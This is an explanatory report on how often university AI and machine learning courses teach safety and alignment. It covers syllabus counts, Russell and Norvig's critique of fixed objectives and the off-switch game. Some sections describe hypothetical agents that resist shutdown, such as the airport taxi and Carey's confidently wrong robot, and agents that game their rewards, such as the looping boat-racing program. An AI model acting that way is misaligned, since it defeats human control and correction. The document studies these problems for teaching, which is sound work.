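# Safety and alignment content in standard machine learning courses

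## What counts as safety content in a machine learning course

Safety content is teaching about how AI systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. It includes robustness (whether a system keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions), badly specified objectives, and alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend). Most people who go on to build AI systems learn the subject in a few core university courses: introductory artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. A core course here means a technical course that most students of a field take, whether or not their degree requires it. Some instructors have added safety content to their core courses as a lecture or a homework, while others teach it in separate electives.

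Whether safety is taught in a separate elective or a core course affects which students learn about it. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), the instructor of Harvard's elective CS 2881 told students to submit a homework to apply for a seat, and assumed that anyone considering the course already expected AI might change the world profoundly. Stanford also has a separate AI safety course, with weekly quizzes and a final project. Students with no prior interest in safety are unlikely to take either. By contrast, *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes a core course, the introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell. Its instructor designed it as a gateway to the later machine learning courses, so students who want those courses take it whatever they think about safety.

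Many universities also have little room for another elective. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) cites an earlier hand count of US and Canadian universities, which found that they most commonly offered three AI courses. At such a university, a safety elective would be a fourth course and would need an instructor.

### What the standard courses teach

Introductory AI courses survey the field. Stanford's *CS221*, which Percy Liang taught in autumn 2025, covers machine learning, search (finding a route or plan among many possible ones), Markov decision processes (mathematical models of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty), game playing, Bayesian networks (diagrams for reasoning with probabilities) and logic. The Bothell course covers much the same classical topics, and its students program a Pac-Man player.

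Machine learning courses leave out most of the search and logic and go further into statistics. Stanford's *CS229* (2026) covers supervised learning (from examples with answers), unsupervised learning (from examples without answers), the theory of when learning works, and some reinforcement learning. Deep learning courses focus on neural networks. UC Berkeley (2026) lists network architectures, backpropagation (an algorithm that calculates how to adjust a network's internal numbers), and applications to images and language. Reinforcement learning courses cover systems that learn by acting. Stanford's *Course Description & Logistics* for CS234 lists planning, exploration and learning from records of past decisions among its topics. In natural language processing, Stanford's CS224N now moves from word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) in the first week to training large language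 models in the fourth.

Stanford terms are ten-week quarters, usually with two lectures a week. Liang's students had 20 lectures, eight homeworks, a three-hour exam and a project. *CS231n* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a deep learning course on computer vision, bases 45% of the grade on three assignments, 20% on a midterm exam and 35% on a project. Software grades the coding section of each assignment, and teaching assistants grade the written section, which is meant to build conceptual understanding. The weights vary widely between courses. CS224N has no exam and bases 48% of the grade on assignments, 49% on the project and 3% on participation. Exams make up 70% of the grade in the University of Rochester's *442 Fall 2026* (2026), an AI course, while the Bothell instructor has dropped exams and expects students to use AI tools in all their work.

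### Training data, loss, reward and policy

Take a program that looks at chest X-rays and reports whether a lung has collapsed, a condition doctors call pneumothorax. Its developers begin with training data: say 100,000 past X-rays, each with a radiologist's label. The model is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it turns each image into a probability for each possible label. A loss function measures how wrong the model is. For classifiers the usual choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that gave the correct label 90% has a loss of about 0.11 on that image; one that gave it 10% has a loss of about 2.30. Training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average loss over all *n* examples:

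L(θ) = (1/n) Σ −log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its label. The formula has no term for the patient, the hospital or the harm from a missed diagnosis, so any change that lowers the average counts as an improvement.

Reinforcement learning has no labels. Instead, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each step. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as which way to turn at a given position in Pac-Man. The agent learns by searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A designer has to write the reward and can write one that doesn't express what they want, which is called reward misspecification.

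### Ethics content and safety content

Ethics content covers bias, privacy, responsibility and the social effects of AI. It overlaps with safety content, but the two come from research communities with different concerns. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s. AI safety started from alignment and system safety, while AI ethics focused on principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, and on the experience of people affected by AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that the two fields diagnose failures differently. Safety researchers often suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the institutions and historical inequities behind the system and ask whose interests the objective represents.

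Ethics and safety content could both cover the X-ray classifier. An instructor teaching ethics would ask which patients the errors harm. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* reports that chest X-ray classifiers have consistently underdiagnosed underserved patients, with even higher rates for people in several such groups at once. A good average score can hide this, as can a score that summarises performance over every possible cut-off, because a hospital uses one particular cut-off to decide who gets follow-up care. The same lecture might also cover whether patients agreed to the use of their images and who is responsible for a missed diagnosis.

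Safety content covers what a model has actually learned and when that will stop working. *SHORTKIT-ML* collects cases in which medical models relied on shortcuts, signals that predict the label in the training data but are not part of the disease. Some models used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Doctors insert these drains to treat the condition, so a model that looks for them does best on patients who have already been diagnosed. In another case, the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture labels perfectly.

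Shortcuts tend to break under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 skin-image classification contest had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each diagnosis) of 82.0% on familiar data and 58.8% on data closer to the variety seen in clinics. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes an eye-disease classifier with near-perfect scores in internal tests and 64.7% accuracy in a clinic. The clinical trial had only 68 cases, but a mistake that any student could make explains part of the gap. The developers had let images of the same patient into both the training set and the test set. When they split the data by patient, F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false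 alarms, fell from 0.93 to 0.62. A safety lecture might also cover whether the model can decline to answer on an unfamiliar image, and whether somebody could fool it with a slightly altered image (an adversarial example).

On a real system, the two lines of questioning soon overlap. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examined disease classifiers that used patients' demographic attributes as shortcuts. Removing those shortcuts narrowed the gap between groups on data like the training data, but the improvement did not hold under distribution shift. A student who knew how to measure fairness but had never heard of distribution shift would have approved the corrected model.

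Research papers seldom connect AI ethics with AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and found common ground in interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), distribution shift, malicious use and the learning of human values. Facial recognition and the lack of recourse against automated decisions appeared almost only in ethics papers, while backdoor attacks and catastrophic risk appeared almost only in safety papers. Some 95% of the papers neither engaged seriously with the other field nor combined its ideas with their own. None of the 59 papers that did both dealt with robustness to attack. A language model sorted the papers and the researchers checked a subset, so these shares are approximate, but Roytburg and Miller found a similar divide when they mapped co-authorship, with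 83% of collaborations staying within one field. An instructor who borrows a ready-made fairness lecture can therefore expect it to contain little on robustness, and a ready-made robustness lecture probably contains little on fairness.

### How much of the course it takes up

Safety content can be as brief as a remark. For example, an instructor explaining the loss function can mention in half a minute that it penalizes a missed collapse and a false alarm equally.

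A single session is a larger commitment, and the smallest that an outsider can see. CS224N has one on "Social and Broader Impacts of NLP (Risks)" in its eighth week. In CS234, "Alignment, Impacts" is the lecture for week 10, the last teaching week. The computer vision course taught by Li and colleagues covers human-centred AI in the last of its 18 lectures. CS234 students sit their midterm in week 5 and a quiz in week 9, so neither test can cover the alignment lecture. The computer vision midterm also comes before the final lecture.

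A lecture or homework that deals with ethics or safety inside a technical course is an integrated module. Homework requires students to apply the material. Liang added a lecture on AI and society in 2025 and followed it with a homework on the same theme, the last of the eight. Stanford's *Syllabus* (2026) for CS230, a general deep learning course, includes a programming assignment on removing bias from word vectors.

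A graded exam question goes a step further, because students revise for exams. A simple question would do. For example, an instructor could print the X-ray classifier's results from two hospitals, then ask why accuracy fell at the second and what test would have caught it. CS230's schedule would allow such a question, since its lecture on interpretability, fairness and the governance of language models comes eight days before the midterm.

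The most extensive form of safety content is a theme that runs through the whole course. The X-ray classifier might first appear in the lecture on data, where students ask which scanners and patients the images came from. It would return in the lectures on loss functions and evaluation, and the final project would require a section on how the student's own system fails. The published schedules of these Stanford courses include no such theme. The curriculum guidelines of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, do not encourage one either. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* lists twelve AI units from the guidelines. "Applications and societal impact" is one of them, alongside search, planning and robotics, and a department could cover it in one block.

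Sessions and homeworks can also disappear from one offering of a course to the next. Stanford's *CS221* ran again in spring 2026 under two other instructors, Moses Charikar and Zachary Robertson. Their schedule had 18 lectures, eight homeworks and two exams, with no lecture or homework on society, though the closing lecture included the future of AI. Two students who took the same course two terms apart may have had quite different amounts of this material.

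### Safety content under other names

Searching lecture titles for the word "safety" misses much of the relevant content. The fourth CS230 lecture is titled "Adversarial Robustness and Generative Models". CS224N covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a lecture titled "Post-training", and the word "aligning" appears only in the reading list. RLHF uses people's comparisons of outputs to train a model to produce the kind they prefer. The instructor of another language course, *Natural Language Processing*, lists RLHF with prompting under "Modern Techniques" and safety under "Advanced Topics".

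How much of a machine learning course counts as safety content depends on how broadly the term is defined. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, which is everyday work in machine learning. They also counted training language models on human feedback, as a remedy for lack of control. Under a definition this broad, a course could contain hours of safety content even if its instructor had never thought about safety. Some of that breadth comes from the search terms, which included "robust" and "align" as well as "safe", though they then excluded papers that gave no safety motivation.

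Keyword counts can also include material unrelated to safety. The CS229 description contains the word "bias", but only in the phrase "bias/variance tradeoffs", where it refers to statistical error rather than prejudice. In introductory AI, "adversarial search" is about playing games against an opponent. Roytburg and Miller faced the same problem when they searched research papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and they used a language model to check each match. Such a check removes false matches, but it cannot find papers or lectures that contain none of the keywords.

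A better test is whether students learn how a system fails and what would prevent it. A lecture that only derives the mathematics of RLHF is engineering, but it becomes safety content if the instructor also explains what the method is supposed to prevent and where it breaks down. Schedules rarely show whether the instructor did this, and the Bothell instructor warns that even a text's presence on a syllabus is no evidence that it shaped the course. The count also depends on which lectures are included. Judging by titles, one of the 19 lectures in CS224N, the session on risks, is about harm. Including the lectures on post-training and interpretability raises the count to three. Researchers who classify topics in published syllabuses have to choose one of these rules before they start.

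## How often standard AI courses include ethics or safety

Researchers usually measure how often AI courses include ethics or safety by collecting published course descriptions and schedules and counting the courses that list particular topics. Almost all of these studies count ethics content, and safety appears, if at all, as one ethics topic among several. In the United States, roughly one AI course in ten lists any ethics, usually for a session or two. Between a third and a little over half of computer science degrees require some ethics, depending on the study, but students may meet that requirement in a course that has little to do with AI.

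### Courses in the United States

*Integrating Ethics within Machine-Learning Courses*, published by Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues in 2019, reports a count that later papers still cite. They collected the 186 AI, machine learning and data science courses at the 20 computer science programs that *U.S. News & World Report* ranked highest. According to Fiesler, a co-author, in *AI Ethics for All*, a course counted if its description, or its syllabus where they could get one, explicitly mentioned ethics, privacy or a similar topic. They tended to count doubtful cases. Thirty-six courses (19%) qualified, but some of those were courses about ethics. Among technical courses, the share was only 12%. These percentages imply that about 20 of 170 technical courses qualified, along with about 16 ethics courses.

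*More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) looked more closely at 20 technical courses from that collection, at 12 universities. The most common topics by far were bias, fairness and privacy. Machine learning researchers often treat these as mathematical concepts, and Garrett and colleagues suspected that the courses did the same. Three courses covered differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect the people in a dataset. Most courses put ethics in the last two classes, and one instructor planned to discuss it only "if time allows", but one course mentioned it on the first day.

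An instructor who falls behind is likely to cut from the end of the course, so some of the courses in the 12% may never have reached their ethics session. The evidence on timing is thin because it comes from 20 courses, many of which published little detail, but some recent schedules also place this material near the end. Stanford's reinforcement learning course, for example, has its alignment lecture in the final teaching week.

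*How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026), a more recent study and the largest US count, examined 955 AI-related syllabuses that top US universities had made public. Only 83 (8.7%) included AI ethics. Most of the 83 were for technical courses, and most set aside one or two sessions for subjects such as algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency and social impact. If a typical course has 20 sessions, ethics probably took up less than 1% of class time across the sample, excluding the few courses devoted to it.

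### Courses in India

Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, applied a similar method to the top 100 engineering institutions in India's national ranking. In June 2025 they collected every computing syllabus they could find online, 3,395 in total, and read the topics and learning outcomes. They found 75 courses (2.2%) that covered AI ethics, either by name or under other headings such as fairness, privacy, or the safety and security of intelligent systems.

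Of those 75 courses, 45 gave ethics a single session and 15 gave it two. Another ten or so spent about a week on it, and five were entirely about AI ethics. More than 90% of the syllabuses listed no reading on the subject, only standard technical textbooks. None described an assessment of it, though an exam could include an ethics question not listed in the syllabus.

An earlier Indian study produced a much higher figure because it counted institutions instead of courses. Raina, Mundra and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Ethics in AI*, drew a random quarter of 100 leading engineering institutions and read their AI course descriptions. At 44% of the institutions that taught AI, no description mentioned AI ethics. Another 40% gave it one or two sessions, and 6% had it in a course title. (These shares add up to 90%, and the text does not explain the rest.)

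The two results are compatible. A university with a hundred computing courses counts as teaching AI ethics if it has one ethics session, and a student there could take every standard AI course and miss that session. Mittal and colleagues found their 75 courses at 22 universities, and fewer than half of the 100 institutions published detailed curricula on their websites. Among the institutions whose courses an outsider could inspect, the share teaching some AI ethics may therefore have been close to what Raina and colleagues found.

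### Degree requirements

Students whose machine learning course leaves out ethics may study it elsewhere in their degree. In *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'*, Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked the requirements of 250 computer science degrees in 33 countries, covering 148 universities from a global top-200 ranking and 102 other US research universities. They looked only for stand-alone courses whose main subject was the ethics, law, policy or social effects of computing.

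| Universities | Ethics course required | One option for meeting a specific requirement | Elective | Not offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public (106) | 45.3% | 5.7% | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| US private (39) | 25.6% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 35.9% |
| Outside the US (105) | 23.8% | 1.9% | 12.4% | 61.9% |
| All (250) | 33.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 46.4% |

Weichert and colleagues suggest that degrees outside the US require ethics less often because many last three years and leave little room for choice. Within the US, higher-ranked universities offered computing ethics courses less often. Of the 26 in the ranking's top 100, 14 offered none, compared with 5 of the 17 ranked between 100 and 200.

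In *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, Barkhuff and Zegura (2026) found a higher share. In their random sample of 100 four-year US programs, which included the small colleges that studies of leading universities leave out, 55% required ethics in some form. Accreditation and a university's research classification both made a large difference. ABET, the main US accreditor of computing degrees, expects graduates to be able to make informed judgments that take ethical principles into account, but it does not require an ethics course.

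Part of the gap between 33% and 55% comes from what the studies counted. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, points out that Barkhuff and Zegura included ethics taught inside other courses, while Weichert and colleagues excluded it. Geography also matters, since 58 of the 145 US programs in the table (40%) required an ethics course. Chance could explain some of the remaining difference, because a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

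*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of how computer science students in Canada and the United States choose jobs, also checked the degree requirements at every institution with more than one response. About 56% required a stand-alone ethics course, and all but one of the others taught ethics through compulsory modules. This suggests that nearly every student is taught some ethics, but students chose whether to answer the survey, so these institutions are not a representative sample.

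Most AI majors and minors do not require a course on the ethics of AI either. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* examined 66 majors and 87 minors in April 2026. More than a third of the majors and just under a quarter of the minors required such a course.

These requirements are weak evidence of what students learn about AI. Weichert and colleagues put "Professional Computing Issues" at King Abdulaziz University in the same category as "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Automation" at Johns Hopkins. The CS2023 curriculum guidelines, which three computing societies issued jointly, recommend that departments teach ethics in separate courses, in technical courses and in final projects.

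### Why the percentages do not show a trend

The two US course counts, 12% in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026, do not show that ethics teaching declined. The 12% covers only technical courses, while the 83 courses in the newer study include some devoted to ethics. The closer match in the older study is 36 of 186, or 19%, which would make the apparent decline steeper.

The samples also differ. Saltz and colleagues looked at courses from 20 elite departments, whereas Aljedaani and Parthasarathy gathered five times as many syllabuses using the looser category "AI-related". Universities have also added many AI courses since 2019. If most of these are narrow technical electives, the share of courses that include ethics could fall even as more students encounter it. The 2019 study could count a course for a passing reference to privacy, but the newer study looked specifically for AI ethics.

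Comparing countries is just as risky. The Indian figure of 2.2% is about a quarter of the US figure of 8.7%, and one researcher worked on both studies. But the Indian figure is a share of computing courses in general, while the US figure is a share of AI-related courses. If one in five of the 3,395 Indian courses was an AI course, and all 75 courses with ethics were among them, the Indian share would be 11%, higher than the US share.

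Program counts can also mislead in the opposite way, by making it look as if nothing has changed. Weichert and colleagues describe a 2006 survey by Michael Quinn in which 55% of 50 US universities required an ethics course taught by the computing department. Barkhuff and Zegura found the same percentage twenty years later. But Quinn sampled mostly smaller public universities, and his 55% excluded ethics taught within other courses and ethics courses taught by other departments. To measure a trend, researchers would have to survey the same departments again and use the same counting rule.

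### What a syllabus can miss

All of the course counts depend on what instructors write down. Garrett and colleagues warn that an instructor may teach ethics without listing it, but later authors sometimes leave out this caveat. Dougherty, for example, writes that only 12% of technical machine learning courses "contained any ethics-related content", when the original researchers had measured explicit mentions. If one in ten of the roughly 150 technical courses with no mention of ethics actually spent a session on it, the true share would be about 21% rather than 12%.

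Asking instructors gives a much higher figure than checking syllabuses. In a 2023 survey that Weichert and colleagues describe, nearly two-thirds of about 140 instructors said that the computing course they taught most often included ethics. That figure is probably too high. The invitation mentioned ethics, which would have put off instructors with no interest in it, and an instructor may count a passing remark that no syllabus would record. The survey also covered every kind of computing course, not just AI. The true share for AI courses is probably between the syllabus counts and the survey figure, and nobody has narrowed that range by observing a random sample of classes.

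Published syllabuses are not a random sample either. Mittal and colleagues expect theirs to over-represent instructors who are comfortable sharing their materials. If those instructors also take more interest in ethics, the true share in India is below 2.2%. Samples of elite universities may instead understate the share, because the highest-ranked US universities were the least likely to offer an ethics course. Even a complete collection would only show what courses covered at one time. Stanford's introductory AI course lost its material on society between two offerings, so a researcher's result would depend on which schedule was online.

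Search terms cause a different kind of error, which affects safety more than ethics. A search for "ethics", "fairness" and "privacy" would miss a lecture that teaches robustness entirely as mathematics, for instance by asking students to train a model against the worst small change to each input. Adding "robustness" to the search creates false matches. Raina and colleagues found that Indian courses often listed robustness next to accuracy as a measure for comparing algorithms, without discussing what happens when a system fails.

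### Counts of safety and alignment topics

No one appears to have published a count of how many core AI courses teach safety or alignment. The ethics figures are not a substitute, because a course can count as including ethics if it has a single session on privacy law.

The closest thing to a count comes from the Indian study, in which Mittal and colleagues sorted the content of their 75 courses into eight themes. Twelve courses (16% of the 75, or 0.35% of the 3,395) covered "AI safety and robustness", which included reliability, resistance to attack, safe reinforcement learning and newer risks from language models. Eight courses covered a separate theme, concerns specific to generative AI, which included value misalignment, misinformation and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). If no course covered both themes, the total would be 20 courses, or 0.59% of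 the 3,395.

Even the higher figure may understate how often courses teach safety. The researchers looked for safety only as a sign of ethics content, so they could have missed a course that taught robustness as a purely technical subject. The denominator also includes computing courses that nobody would expect to cover AI safety. On the other hand, some of the 12 courses may be among the five devoted to AI ethics, which are not core courses.

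Safety is harder to find in the US studies. Garrett and colleagues also reviewed 31 stand-alone AI ethics courses, and 26% of them covered the future of AI, a category that included superintelligence and the future of jobs. Some courses discussed whether AI might threaten human existence, but the researchers classified this as philosophy, along with human dignity and the meaning of life. Their account of the 20 technical courses has no category for safety, robustness or alignment. Several of those courses may still have taught robustness, since the researchers were looking for ethics and many of the syllabuses gave little detail.

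In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) surveyed AI safety teaching by reviewing the public pages of nine offerings, six international and three Japanese. They called the survey "illustrative rather than exhaustive". It includes Stanford's introduction to AI safety, a student-led course at Berkeley and a program run by the non-profit BlueDot Impact. All nine are stand-alone courses, programs or seminar series, so the survey cannot show how often standard machine learning courses cover safety.

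Tan and colleagues also graded each offering on whether students practised technical safety work, such as attacking a model or replicating a safety paper. They rated Princeton's seminar "Limited" in their table, but wrote in the text that its students complete coding projects that replicate or extend technical safety papers. If specialists grade a course with "AI Safety" in its title inconsistently, a single lecture in a general course will be even harder to classify from the course schedule.

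## Introductory AI courses and the critique of fixed objectives

Introductory AI courses teach students to build agents, programs that observe their surroundings and act to achieve a goal. The designer supplies the goal, and the agent treats it as complete and correct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, argues that this is the wrong foundation for powerful machines, because people cannot write down everything they care about. In 2020 he and Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, added that argument to the fourth edition of their textbook, the best-selling one in the field. An instructor who follows the new edition therefore covers this safety problem in chapter 1, as part of defining AI.

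### Agents that maximize a given objective

UC Berkeley (2021) opened CS 188, its introductory AI course, by defining a rational agent as one that selects actions to maximize its expected utility, with Pac-Man as an example. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. An agent rarely knows exactly what an action will lead to, so it averages the utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and picks the action with the highest average:

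a* = argmaxₐ Σₛ P(s | a) U(s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome s, and U(s) is the utility of that outcome. The agent can learn P from experience, but U comes from the designer.

The formula connects topics that might otherwise look unrelated. In route finding, U is higher for shorter routes. In a game, it is the final score, and in a Markov decision process, it is the total reward. The algorithms differ in how they find the best action, but all take U as an input.

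In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, a machine optimizes a fixed objective that people give it. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* quotes Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and not about ends. This model fails when the objective leaves out something that matters. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving taxi to reach the airport as quickly as possible. If the objective includes only travel time, hitting a cyclist counts against the taxi only if it slows the car. The designer can add a penalty for that but will probably forget something else, and a more capable agent will find more ways to save time by sacrificing whatever is missing. The taxi also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the airport while it is off.

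### What changed in the fourth edition

In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell summed up the first three editions of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* as "objective given to machine". The preface to the fourth edition drops that assumption and describes a system that may be uncertain about what people want and has to learn it.

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* already warned that a vacuum-cleaning robot scored on how much dirt it picks up could dump the dirt and pick it up again. It also had a section near the end on the ethics and risks of AI. Its remedy for the vacuum cleaner was to choose a better score, while the fourth edition adds that the machine should not treat any score as final. The contents pages of the Global Edition show where this material appears.

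| Section | What it adds | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 What Is AI? | The critique of the standard model, at the end | Part of 4 pages |
| 1.5 Risks and Benefits of AI | Misuse, accidents and the control problem | 3 pages |
| 15.7 Unknown Preferences | Machines that defer to people | 4 pages |
| 17.2 Non-Cooperative Game Theory | Assistance games, in one subsection | Part of 21 pages |
| 23.6 Apprenticeship and Inverse Reinforcement Learning | Working out a reward from behavior | 3 pages |
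| 26.8 Humans and Robots | Robots that predict and learn from people | 7 pages |
| 28.3 The Ethics of AI | Weapons, privacy, fairness, jobs and safety | 19 pages |

Sections 1.5, 15.7, 23.6 and 26.8 total 17 pages, or 1.6% of a main text of about 1,055 pages. Including the whole ethics section raises the share to 3.4%, although most of that section is about other subjects. The chapters on search, constraint satisfaction, games, planning and Markov decision processes take up about 220 pages, and nearly all of their algorithms start from a known goal, cost function or reward. Many other chapters, such as those on Bayesian networks and computer vision, are about estimating facts and could be used with either model.

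This imbalance is partly justified, because a machine that is unsure what people want still has to plan and so needs the same search and planning algorithms. But an instructor can teach those 220 pages exactly as before, and a student who skips a few short sections would hardly notice that the definition of AI had changed.

### Learning the objective from people

Russell's alternative has three principles, which he set out in the 2019 slides. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and it learns about them from human behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, gives a mathematical model of these principles. Russell now calls this model an assistance game.

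The game has two players, a person and a robot, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ, which stands for the person's preferences. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. When the person takes an action a, the robot updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ)

The term P(a | θ) is the robot's model of how someone with preferences θ would behave. The robot then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, given everything it has seen.

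*Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book for general readers, gives a small example in which Harriet values a paperclip at θ dollars and a staple at 1 − θ dollars. The robot considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 52 cents to Harriet and a staple 48 cents. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth $1.04, rather than one of each, worth $1.00. But the robot would take this to mean she strongly preferred paperclips, and would make 90 of them, worth $46.80. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth $50, so Harriet gives up four cents to gain $3.20. She does best to make one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 44.6 and 55.4 cents. A robot that assumed she was working only for herself would misread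 her, so the robot has to interpret her actions partly as teaching.

### The off-switch example

The textbook also uses a simplified assistance game to explain why a machine might let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the original version as *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide.

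Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to someone who knows the action's value, that person allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −10. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so deferring is the robot's best option.

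People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the value of deferring is:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is greater than 2 only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, which means the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

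| Chance that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer to someone who never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 0 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 | 1% |

A machine with a fixed objective in effect assigns a 100% chance to that objective being right. It therefore gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge, and loses by deferring to anyone who sometimes makes mistakes.

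### Objections to the model

The last row of the table is the basis of an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can from people, it has little reason to let them overrule it. A defender can reply that a machine with accurate beliefs about someone's preferences would serve that person well by acting on them.

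That reply fails if the machine is confidently wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that an error in the designers' model of possible rewards can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the example above, suppose the robot assigns a 99% chance that the action is good, the true chance is 60%, and the person errs 2% of the time. The robot calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.7 for deferring, so it acts. The true expected values are 2 and 5.8, so it should have deferred. Instead of a correct objective, the designers now have to write a correct range of possible objectives and a correct model of the person. This may be easier, since a range can be wide, but they can still make a serious mistake.

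Learning preferences from behavior is also harder than the model implies. Someone who makes a losing move in chess may want to lose or may have overlooked something. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that a machine cannot separate a person's preferences from their mistakes using behavior alone, even if it favors simple explanations. It also needs assumptions about how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are a poor stand-in for human values and that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role. An assistance game with only one person, Harriet, also does not specify what a machine should do when millions of people want different things.

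Most of these critics agree that designers will get objectives wrong but dispute whether uncertainty is enough of a remedy, and none of their objections is a defense of the fixed objective. The objections would make good discussion material for an introductory course, since the off-switch example needs only simple probability.

### Which parts of the book students read

According to the publisher's note in *Human Compatible*, more than 1,300 universities use Russell and Norvig's textbook, but that is weak evidence of how many students read the critique. In autumn 2024, UT Austin put "AI Ethics and Society" in the first week of its introductory course. The required reading from chapter 1 stopped at the end of section 1.1. In the fourth edition, that section ends with the critique of the standard model, so students with that edition would have read a short version of it. The rest of the chapter,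 including the section on risks, was optional, though the instructors recommended at least skimming it. The next two weeks covered search and constraint satisfaction.

Other courses require even less. San José State University's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* lists the fourth edition as optional in autumn 2026, and its learning goals include alpha-beta pruning (a way to search game trees faster) and proofs in formal logic. CS 221, Stanford's introductory AI course, has no required textbook. At the University of Washington Bothell, the instructor listed Russell and Norvig in 2023 and 2026 but did not base the course on the book in either year.

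Instructors can teach the problem without the book. A spring 2026 lecture at the University of Illinois included mathematical models of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its objective while defeating the objective's purpose.

### Faulty objectives in Stanford's CS 221

Stanford's CS 221 has covered faulty objectives in several forms. In autumn 2023, about 30 slides dealt with the course's *Ethics and responsibility* theme, and two of them covered this subject. One was about a boat-racing program that went in circles to collect points, and the other was about whether clicks are a good objective for an internet company. According to the notes, designers use substitutes such as clicks because they cannot measure happiness or productivity.

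Later modules went further. Caldwell, Kwak and Rivera, in *The AI Alignment Problem*, asked students whether alignment means doing what a person instructs or what the person intends, and pointed out that no instruction can capture everything someone wants. Deng and Rivera, in *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Systems with Human Intent*, compared two ways to keep a learning agent safe. One is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer writes safety limits separately from the reward. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward J(π) among those that satisfy

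J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_c(π) is the expected cost of unsafe behavior and d is the highest cost that the designer will accept. The other is to train a model of the reward on human feedback. Deng and Rivera listed weaknesses of both: the agent may find unsafe behavior that the constraints do not cover, or learn to exploit the reward model.

Neither constraints nor human feedback makes the problem an assistance game. Constraints are another fixed specification, and an agent trained on human feedback usually treats the finished reward model as its objective. Training on feedback follows Russell's principle of learning from people, but it gives the agent no reason to defer to them when the learned reward might be wrong.

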